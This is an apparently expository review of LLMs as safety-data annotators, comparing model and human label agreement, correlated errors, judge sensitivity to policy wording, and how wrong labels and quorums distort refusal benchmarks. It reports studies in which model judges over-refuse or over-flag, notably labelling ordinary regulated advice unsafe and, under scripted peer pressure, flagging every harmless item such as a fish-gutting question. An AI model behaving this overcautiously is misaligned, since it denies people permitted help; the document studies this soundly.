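To check GPT-4's labels for the *WildGuard* training data, Rao and colleagues collected human votes on 500 items. GPT-4's agreement with those votes is easier to interpret when compared with a person's. The table shows estimates of how often one more rater from the same crowd would have agreed with a majority of three. The estimates use the kappas from WildGuardTest and assume an even split between labels and equally hard items.

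| Question | GPT-4 matched the vote | One more human rater (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | 92% | 84% |
| Is the response harmful? | 82% | 81% |
| Did the model refuse? | 95% | 91% |

On this estimate, GPT-4 was a better substitute for the panel than another crowdworker on two questions and about equal on response harm. The human estimates would be higher if one label were much more common, so the comparison may overstate GPT-4's performance relative to crowdworkers.

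In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared GPT-4 with human raters more directly, using 112 people's ratings of the 350 conversations in the smaller DICES set. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of people who rated each conversation unsafe, which put GPT-4 at the 81st percentile of individual raters.

GPT-4 disagreed with the crowd mainly on two kinds of conversation. It labelled as safe 27 conversations that most people labelled unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a subject such as health or relationships. It labelled as unsafe 21 that most people labelled safe, usually because the chatbot had made a biased remark or failed to condemn one. A guard model trained on GPT-4's labels would therefore learn a different policy on advice and prejudice from the crowd's, whereas random mistakes would partly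 cancel out over a dataset.

GPT-4 also couldn't predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the real differences between the groups, so it couldn't have replaced raters from a group that a request was likely to harm.

The strongest evidence for replacing human raters with language models comes from outside safety. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowdworkers repeat labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. The recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and much better than the crowdworkers did. Models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the students, and clearer instructions improved agreement among people and between people and models.

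This is good evidence that current models can apply written definitions about as reliably as careful people. However, the three students also wrote the paper, and they wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, which was one of the raters. Such instructions may suit models particularly well. Deciding whether a speech mentions a topic also depends less on values than deciding whether a joke is harmful.

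*IndicSafe* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a replacement for human raters on safety labels in South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled chatbot responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them, 5% of the total. The average kappa was 0.64, and it rose only to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. The paper takes this rise as a sign that many disagreements were borderline, but such a small increase suggests that many others were not.

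### A panel of five models

*Code as a Weapon*, released in May 2026, used a panel of five models from five companies and no human raters. It pooled 6,675 requests from eight published collections of malicious-code requests, and each model labelled every request as seeking either software that would run or information. A label needed three of the five votes. The models didn't judge whether a request was harmful, because that had already been determined in the source collections.

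The rule kept 6,671 requests, of which 4,748 asked for software and 1,923 for information. Keeping 99.9% says little about the quality of the labels, because with five yes-or-no votes one side always has at least three. A request can be undecided only if a vote is missing. That happened because a content filter at one provider blocked 123 requests before the model could label them. On four of those, the other models split 2–2. (The paper says in one place that the filter played no part in the four undecided requests, which its own rule makes impossible.)

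Fleiss' kappa was 0.767 on the 6,552 requests that all five models labelled. Tightening the rule would have removed more requests, but not many at first.

| Matching votes required | Requests kept |
|---|---|
| Three | 99.9% |
| Four | 95.0% |
| Five | 76.9% |

Four of the models agreed closely, with pairwise kappas from 0.80 to 0.87. The fifth, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had kappas of 0.63 to 0.73 with the rest. Dropping it would have raised the panel's kappa to 0.832, so a project that picks its panel by kappa would drop it. But a model that makes different mistakes from the others may be the most useful member, and only trusted labels can show whether its dissenting votes were right.

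The panel's labels were highly reproducible. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes an earlier version of the collection, in which a panel of five commercial models labelled 3,133 of the same requests with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876. Where both panels reached a label, the labels matched with a Cohen's kappa of 0.952. The panels weren't fully independent, since both used the same instructions and examples, one model served on both, and each panel included a different version of another model.

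None of these figures shows whether people would give the same labels. *Code as a Weapon* acknowledges this and proposes a check in which two people label 300 requests. Until that check is done, 0.767 measures only how well five models agree. A panel that had to judge harm would probably have agreed less, because the distinction between software and information is fairly concrete.

### When models disagree

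How well models agree depends on the question and the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* had six models judge a chatbot's answers to 56 English requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, and to 300 that sought advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance.

| Question | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Alpha | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Alpha |
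|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | 95% | 0.90 | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Is the response helpful? | 90% | 0.78 | 90% | 0.19 |
| Is the response safe? | 92% | 0.60 | 74% | −0.04 |

The models agreed more about refusal than about harm, as the human raters in WildGuardTest did. On regulated advice, they agreed about safety no better than chance, partly because they applied different policies. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other models mostly labelled it safe. The instructions didn't specify whether a chatbot may give this advice, so adding more votes wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

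A model's consistency did not show how good its ratings were. GPT-4o mini, which had written all the answers, gave the same safety verdict to every piece of regulated advice in all six languages tested, so its perfectly consistent verdicts couldn't distinguish one answer from another.

Oesterling and colleagues compared five models and found that pairs of them gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of items in the part of BeaverTails about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Extrapolating from this disagreement between models, they suggest that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the data, which nobody has done. The BeaverTails annotators' own agreement of 81.68% is more direct evidence about people. It implies that two annotators disagreed on about 18% of items, although combined labels would probably change less often than individual ones.

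### The wording of the policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether models' judgements depend on a policy's meaning or its wording. The items were records of actions by AI agents. Many came from ASSEBench, a dataset in which people labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues treated an item as clear if its two labels matched and as ambiguous if they differed.

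They first reran the same prompt to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording. The rate ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. They then reworded the policy, and three people confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. Moving the exceptions to the front changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts 9.1 percentage points more often than rerunning did. Restructuring sentences changed Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts 10.4 points more often than rerunning did.

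Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32–71% of the models' verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". So the models respond to a policy's meaning, and in the right direction. Whether they respond by the right amount is less clear, since one model changed more than twice as many verdicts as another on the same kind of items.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, was at least as stable under rewording as under reruns. Weng and colleagues' rating of "fragile" therefore seems too harsh. They based it partly on the finding that 31% of the model's changed verdicts were on clear items under equivalent wording, but ordinary rerun noise would produce a share of about 30% if about half the items were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. For the smaller models, the comparison with reruns is better evidence of a real problem.

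A stable verdict can also be wrong. In one example, an agent refused an illegal request, and the judge repeatedly called its behaviour unsafe. When Weng and colleagues moved an irrelevant exception, the verdict changed to "safe". They rightly count this change as a failure of the judge, but the second verdict looks correct.

### Why a quorum of models can mean less

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and go through similar safety training, so they could easily learn the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models' errors coincide when they choose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five open models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on a general benchmark and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF,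 a safety dataset. At those correlations, three models are worth about 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found similar overlap in errors outside safety, with all nine models wrong on 5.1% of items.

On the safety dataset, the three frontier models matched the reference label 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote matched it only 68% of the time.

Correlated errors can greatly weaken a five-of-six quorum. Suppose six models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, only about 0.2% of the labels that pass the quorum are wrong. If the models all share one answer on 56% of requests and judge the rest independently, which gives an error correlation of 0.56, about 13% of the labels that pass are wrong. A single model would be wrong on 20%, so the panel still helps, but much less than it would if the errors were independent.

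Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, because good models will all appear wrong on an item whose label is wrong. If 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and each model independently makes mistakes on another 4% of items, the models' measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels, but on the less accurate open models, where wrong labels matter less. They also don't identify the cause of the correlation, so shared training is a plausible but unestablished explanation.

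Human raters share mistakes too, and hardly anyone has measured how often. But a project can recruit people with different backgrounds and knowledge, whereas using models from different companies seems to help little. Models from different companies were wrong on the same items about as often as three Gemini models were. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. Adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of models from 2.0 to 3.1 on the safety dataset, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%.

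A larger panel of models doesn't necessarily agree more with human raters. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared models with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on harmful posts about US elections, and a vote of five models agreed with the crowdworkers slightly less.

### Peer pressure

Models can also influence one another if they see each other's answers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open models judge items from six datasets, including XSTest, BeaverTails and WildGuard. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading one line from each of six invented peers, who either abstained or all gave the wrong label. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

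For example, all six models initially labelled the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe. After the peers labelled it unsafe, all six changed their answer.

| Harmless items flagged as harmful | Average model | Panel | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| After six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| After six peers gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

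Even when rating alone, the models shared many false alarms, so voting helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Asking them again in the presence of silent peers raised the average false-alarm rate by 20 points. Showing them the wrong label raised it by another 31 points, and the panel flagged every harmless item.

A stricter quorum wouldn't have fixed the panel's errors. Every harmless item got at least four "harmful" votes, and the average was 5.25, so at least 62% of the items got five or six.

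The pressure mostly pushed models towards "unsafe" labels. When models had disagreed with an "unsafe" label, they adopted it about 75% of the time, compared with about 17% for a "safe" label, though the two figures come from different mixes of items and models. The panel's rate of missed harmful items barely changed, from 6.3% to 7.7%. In a labelling project, this kind of pressure would therefore mostly cause harmless requests to be labelled "harmful", and a model that sensibly answered them would look unsafe.

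The six models were small and judged poorly even without peers. Among four OpenAI models tested on about 40 harmless items per dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every "safe" verdict, GPT-4.1 mini changed 8–20% and GPT-5.4 mini changed 12–58%. The experiment doesn't show how the strongest current models would behave, and the peers' messages were scripted rather than taken from a real discussion.

A project can easily keep models from influencing each other by giving each one the request and the policy in a separate session and combining the votes afterwards, just as it would keep human raters from seeing each other's answers. Telling a model afterwards to think independently is a poor substitute. For the one model that Hu and Qu could test reliably, this reversed only 44% of the changed verdicts.

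### The case for models

Models are far cheaper than people. The panel in *Code as a Weapon* produced 33,375 judgments through free or flat-rate services. WildGuardTest's reported total implies an average of about 83 cents per human judgment, and at that rate the panel's judgments would have cost about $28,000. That estimate may be too high, because the panel sorted each request into one of two groups, which is quicker than answering WildGuardTest's three questions about a request and a response.

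Low cost also makes it practical to revise a policy. A model can relabel the entire dataset whenever a rule changes, which would be slow and expensive with human raters.

A model applies the same instructions to every item, without fatigue or boredom. Rerunning an identical prompt still changed up to 7% of verdicts in Weng and colleagues' tests. But a project can measure that noise in an afternoon, while testing whether people repeat their own labels requires bringing them back days later.

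For raters, the most important argument for using models is that fewer people have to read threats, abuse and descriptions of violence. Models can't remove this burden completely. The filter that blocked 123 malicious-code requests rejected 22% of AdvBench, a collection of explicitly harmful requests. If a service refuses to process the worst material, people may have to read the items that using models was meant to spare them.

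### Checking models against people

Human votes on a few hundred well-chosen items can show whether a model is fit to label the rest. Several people should judge each item independently, without seeing the model's answer. The project can then leave out one person at a time and compare how often that person and the model each match the majority vote of the others. A model that does as well as the people is a reasonable replacement for one of them, at least for the policy and kind of request tested.

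The sample needs enough harmful items to test whether the model can find them, which the PowerBench sample lacked. It also needs enough items in each language and category of harm, because a model can fail in one of these and still have a good average. In *BabelSafe*, for example, the human majority matched the labels 82.7% of the time, but the check used only 20 responses per language setting. The margin of error for any one language is therefore about 16 points, so the check can't show which languages have bad labels.

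Disagreement between models is an easy way to choose items for human review, since models tend to disagree on the same texts that people do. But a project that reviews only those items will miss the mistakes that all its models share, so it should also review a random sample of unanimous items. If 1% of the unanimous labels are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label.

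Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared mistakes and to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data. They tested this on eight factuality datasets, with 100 human-labelled examples each, and the procedure chose a plain majority every time. The trusted labels were still useful for measuring how often that majority was wrong.

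## How labelling choices change benchmark scores and model comparisons

Whether people or models supply the labels, some labels will be wrong, and each wrong one affects the scores of the models tested on it. Suppose 5% of the yes-or-no labels in a test are wrong at random, and a guard model gives the right answer 98% of the time. It matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its score is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or 93.2%. A guard model that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%. If $a$ is a model's true accuracy and $e$ is the share of wrong labels, then

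$$\text{score} = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

If 5% of a benchmark's binary labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model scores only 95%, and a 3-point gap between two guard models shrinks to 2.7 points. The better model still tends to score higher. Because both models are scored against the same wrong labels, the benchmark needs only about 24% more items to detect the smaller gap as reliably as the original one.

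Mistakes that a model shares with the raters distort the comparison much more, because they can reverse the ranking. Suppose 50 of the test's 1,000 requests are mislabelled, and the weaker model gets 50 requests wrong. If 25 of its mistakes fall on mislabelled requests, they count as correct answers, and it scores 95.0%, above the better model's 93.2%. Sharing 17 wrong labels would be enough to put it ahead. A guard model trained on labels from the same crowd or language model could easily share that many.

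Wrong labels also matter more when the rate being measured is small. Suppose 5% of the requests labelled harmless are really harmful. A model that refuses every harmful request and 1% of the truly harmless ones will appear to have a false-refusal rate of about 6%, though most of the refusals counted as false will be correct. A model that also refuses every harmful request but wrongly refuses twice as many harmless ones will appear to have a rate of 6.9%.

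### What a quorum does to false-refusal rates

A one-sided quorum can label many harmful requests as harmless. Suppose six independent raters, each right 80% of the time, label 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and a request counts as harmful only if at least five of the six say so. About 328 of the harmful requests meet the quorum. The other 172 enter the benchmark as harmless, along with about 499 of the requests that really are harmless. A model that refuses exactly the 500 harmful requests makes no mistakes, but its measured false-refusal rate is 172 out of 671, or 26%.

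The table compares this model with two others whose behaviour follows the raters' votes. Real models wouldn't follow the votes so closely, but these extreme cases show which behaviour scores well under each rule.

| The model refuses | Real mistakes | False refusals, one-sided quorum | False refusals, two-sided quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests and no others | None | 26% | 0.2% |
| Only requests with at least five "harmful" votes | Answers 172 harmful requests | 0% | 0% |
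| Everything except requests with at least five "harmless" votes | Refuses 172 harmless requests | 51% | 0% |

Under the one-sided quorum, the model that helps with 172 harmful requests looks best. Because it refuses every request labelled harmful, measuring both kinds of error wouldn't reveal this failure.

The two-sided quorum drops the 343 requests on which neither label got five votes. The first model is no longer unfairly faulted, but all three models now look nearly perfect because nearly all the differences between them were on the dropped requests. The test has become easier, and its scores can't be used to distinguish a sensible model from a reckless or timid one. A project could avoid both problems by having an expert label the undecided requests and reporting the scores on them separately.

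The effect is smaller in the Adversarial Nibbler votes, where raters disagreed less about most prompt-image pairs. A one-sided five-of-six rule would label 2,630 pairs safe, including 196 that most of the trained raters had called unsafe. A filter that always followed the majority of trained raters would therefore have a false-alarm rate of 7.5%.

### Judges tested on undisputed responses

Removing disputed items also makes the automatic judges used to count refusals look more accurate than they are. The panel of three guard models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* matched the annotators on all 39 unanimous responses but their majority on only 6 of the 11 disputed ones, little better than chance.

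In all five errors, the panel called a response a refusal when the human majority didn't. In two of them, the chatbot declined to supply things that don't exist, the medical records of Sherlock Holmes and the GPS coordinates of Wonderland. The panel counted 25 refusals in the sample, so the human majority disagreed with a fifth of them (95% interval about 9% to 39%). A benchmark that relied on this panel could overstate refusals by a similar amount, and a check of the 39 unanimous responses would not have revealed it.

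The *WildGuard* classifier alone matched the human majority on 48 of the 50 responses, more than the three-judge panel that included it. The other two judges outvoted it on three of those 48.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that the choice of human labels can also change a comparison between judges. It checked both the *WildGuard* classifier and string matching, which looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", against three annotators.

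| Human labels used | *WildGuard* classifier agrees | String matching agrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 unanimous responses | 96.3% | 90.0% | 6.3 points |
| Annotator 1 | 88.0% | 87.6% | 0.4 points |
| Annotator 2 | 94.9% | 84.1% | 10.8 points |
| Annotator 3 | 90.0% | 86.9% | 3.1 points |

If annotator 1 had labelled every response, the classifier would have scored barely higher than a list of phrases. The classifier agreed most with annotator 2, whom the other two outvoted most often. That helps explain why its agreement falls to 89.5% when measured against the majority label on all 450 responses.

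The published examples suggest that the dispute was partly about what counts as a refusal. When someone asked where to take a friend for dinner, the chatbot asked what the friend liked to eat, and the classifier labelled this a refusal. When someone asked how to "annihilate" bed bugs, the chatbot said it couldn't give specific pest control advice but offered general information. The researchers consider such cases ambiguous rather than systematic errors by the classifier. But if a judge consistently counts clarifying questions as refusals, chatbots that ask more clarifying questions will get worse false-refusal scores. A rule for labelling these questions would address this better than removing the disputed responses.

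### What to do with "needs caution"

The two versions of Aegis-Guard, a guard model from 2024, differ in one labelling choice. The training data had a "needs caution" category for borderline content, which the Defensive version treats as harmful and the Permissive version treats as harmless. Rao and colleagues tested both versions, and the scores below are F1 scores. They are now of historical interest, but the comparison still shows how much the choice can matter.

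| Test | Defensive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, WildGuardTest | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| Harmful responses, WildGuardTest | 49.1 | 56.4 |
| Harmful requests, HarmBench | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| Harmful requests, OpenAI's moderation test set | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| Harmful requests, average of five public datasets | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The labelling choice moves several scores by about seven points, some up and some down. HarmBench's requests are all meant to be harmful, so flagging more of them can only raise the score. On a dataset with many harmless requests, flagging more produces false alarms. The two versions have the same average over the five public datasets, so the average hides these differences.

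The difference was much larger when Rao and colleagues used the two versions as filters for Tulu 2, an open chatbot, on 2,000 harmful jailbreak requests and 250 harmless requests written in a similar style. Without a filter, 79.8% of the harmful requests succeeded. The Defensive version cut this to 12.4%, but the chatbot then refused 16% of the harmless requests. The Permissive version cut it to 32.7%, with 3.6% of the harmless requests refused. A developer choosing between them has to decide how many refused harmless requests to accept for each blocked attack, and whoever chooses a label for "needs caution" makes that decision for them in advance.

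### More requests or more raters

A project that can afford 3,000 votes can collect one vote on each of 3,000 requests, three on each of 1,000, or six on each of 500. Suppose every request has one right label and raters independently get 13% wrong, which is roughly the error rate implied by WildGuardTest's kappa of 0.55. The project wants to compare two guard models, one right 98% of the time and the other 95%, whose mistakes are unrelated. It labels each request by majority vote and breaks ties with a coin toss.

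| Requests × votes | Wrong labels | Measured scores | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 13% | 85.5% and 83.3% | 4.7 |
| 1,000 × 3 | 4.6% | 93.6% and 90.8% | 3.3 |
| 500 × 6 | 1.8% | 96.3% and 93.4% | 2.5 |

The standard error is the typical size of the random variation in the gap, so a larger number in the last column means a clearer difference between the models. Collecting one vote per request separates the models best, even though 13% of the labels are wrong, but it makes their scores far too low. The best way to spend the money therefore depends on whether the goal is to find out which model is better or how good each one is. It also depends on whether the labelling errors are random, because even thousands of single votes can't correct a mistake that the raters share with one of the models.

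The same logic applies when researchers rank models by an average score. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be how much the true difference between two models varies from request to request, and $\sigma_r^2$ how much individual ratings of that difference vary on the same request. With $N$ requests and $K$ independent ratings of each, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{NK}=\frac{K\sigma_i^2+\sigma_r^2}{NK}.$$

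If the budget $NK$ is fixed, raising $K$ only makes the variance larger.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found that rankings of machine translation systems were consistently more stable when studies collected one rating per document than when they used the same number of ratings to rate half as many documents twice. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators judging each document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. They measured stability by how often a repeat study ranked the systems in the same order wherever the original study had found a statistically significant difference.

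Having the same translator judge every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability for English–German, compared with assigning translations without regard to document or system. This should carry over to harm benchmarks, because a strict rater who judges every model's response to a request is equally strict with each model. The advice about single ratings is less certain to carry over, since the raters were trained experts and the study compared only one rating with two.

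### When the target is the spread of opinion

Collecting one rating per request works badly if the aim is to test how well models predict how divided people are. Suppose 70% of people consider a request harmful, and one model correctly predicts 70% while another predicts 100%. If the project scores each prediction by its distance from the raters' average, and collects only one rating, that average is either 0 or 1. The correct model is then off by 0.42 on average and the overconfident one by only 0.30, so the overconfident model scores better. The correct model's average error falls to 0.21 with three ratings and 0.11 with ten, while the overconfident model's stays at 0.30.

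In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between two models, based on seven datasets that included ratings of toxic comments and offensive tweets. For each simulated item, they drew an average rating and a spread from distributions fitted to the real data, then used these to generate as many individual ratings as they wanted. One simulated model answered as the human raters did, and the other was slightly worse. Because they knew which model was better, they could measure how much data a significance test needed to detect the difference.

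For many scores, 5 to 10 ratings per item weren't enough. When the models were scored by the average distance between each model's mean answer and the raters' mean, even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item. For a fixed budget, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could make the difference between the models easier to detect.

This result depended on the choice of score. If the score only counted which model came closer on each item, adding items could help more than adding ratings per item. This is because a small change in an item's average rating always changes the measured distance but often leaves the same model closer.

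The recommendation of up to 100 ratings calls for some caution. The two datasets described in most detail have only five ratings per item, so results for much larger panels depend on the assumed shape of the distributions. The simulations also increased the number of answers from each model along with the human ratings, so some of the benefit comes from averaging out the models' randomness, which is much cheaper than hiring more people.

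In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to categorical labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They found that about 1,000 ratings could be enough if each item had more than ten. According to The Decoder, the right balance between items and raters again depended on what was being measured. Majority-vote scores needed many items with fewer raters each, while capturing the range of opinion needed fewer items with more raters each.

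### Allowing for each rater's habits

These simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person, although real raters label many items and may be strict or lenient on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* therefore resampled whole raters from real datasets. The researchers drew items and raters at random, with repeats allowed, to create a reference set of labels. They simulated the better "model" by drawing another set of raters for the same items, and the worse one by also replacing 30% of the responses at random. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of budget and ratings per item.

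The table gives the smallest budget that detected the difference and, in brackets, the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget. "Distance" compares the shares of raters who chose each label. For D3code, a dataset of offensive language rated in 21 countries, the researchers resampled ratings separately for each item and did not track raters across items.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the most common label | Distance between label shares |
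|---|---|---|
| DICES, whole raters | 5,000 ratings (40) | 1,000 ratings (100) |
| D3code, separate ratings | 10,000 ratings (100) | 1,000 ratings (100) |
| Toxic comments, batches of raters | 2,500 ratings (1) | 1,000 ratings (20) |

On DICES, comparing label shares took a fifth as many ratings as comparing the most common labels, because shares distinguish a 60–40 split from a 95–5 split even when the most common label is the same. When the researchers replaced only 20% of the responses, they could not detect the difference in accuracy with up to 50,000 ratings, but they could detect the difference in distance between label shares with 2,500.

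The toxic comments seem to need only one rating each for accuracy, but this may be an artefact of having only five raters per comment to draw from. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results were much like those for the toxic comments.

The DICES result has a different limitation because the same raters judge every conversation. With one rating per conversation, one person would label the entire test. On a marketplace, 500 people could each label a few requests, and their individual habits would largely average out even with one vote per request. The 40 or 100 ratings therefore partly reflect the need for many different raters across the test rather than many raters per item.

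A budget of 1,000 ratings with 100 per item also covers only ten conversations. That is enough in the simulation because the worse model makes extra mistakes everywhere, but real models often differ on particular kinds of request. If one model fails mainly on requests in code words, and these make up 5% of the pool, ten randomly chosen requests will include no coded ones 60% of the time. This may explain much of the conflict with Riley and colleagues, who used real translation systems whose relative quality varied from document to document.

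Most refusal benchmarks are used to compare models and have one right label per request, set by a policy, so extra money is usually better spent on more requests once the labels are reasonably accurate. A benchmark meant to measure divided opinion needs many more raters per request, even if it then covers fewer requests. A false-refusal benchmark falls between the two, because it needs to cover a broad range of requests while keeping nearly all harmful ones out of its harmless set.

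A pilot study can help a project balance the number of requests against the number of raters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains how to use *generalizability theory*, which splits the variation in scores into parts due to the models, the items (here, requests), the raters and other sources. A project can estimate these parts from a small set of requests with several ratings each, then calculate how many requests and raters it needs to reach a chosen reliability.

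Testing whether an AI judge can replace human raters may take less data than comparing two similar models. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test for this purpose, used three human ratings per item on 20 datasets. Models that passed with 300 items had usually already passed with about 100, though the underlying statistic needed more items to stabilise where raters agreed less.
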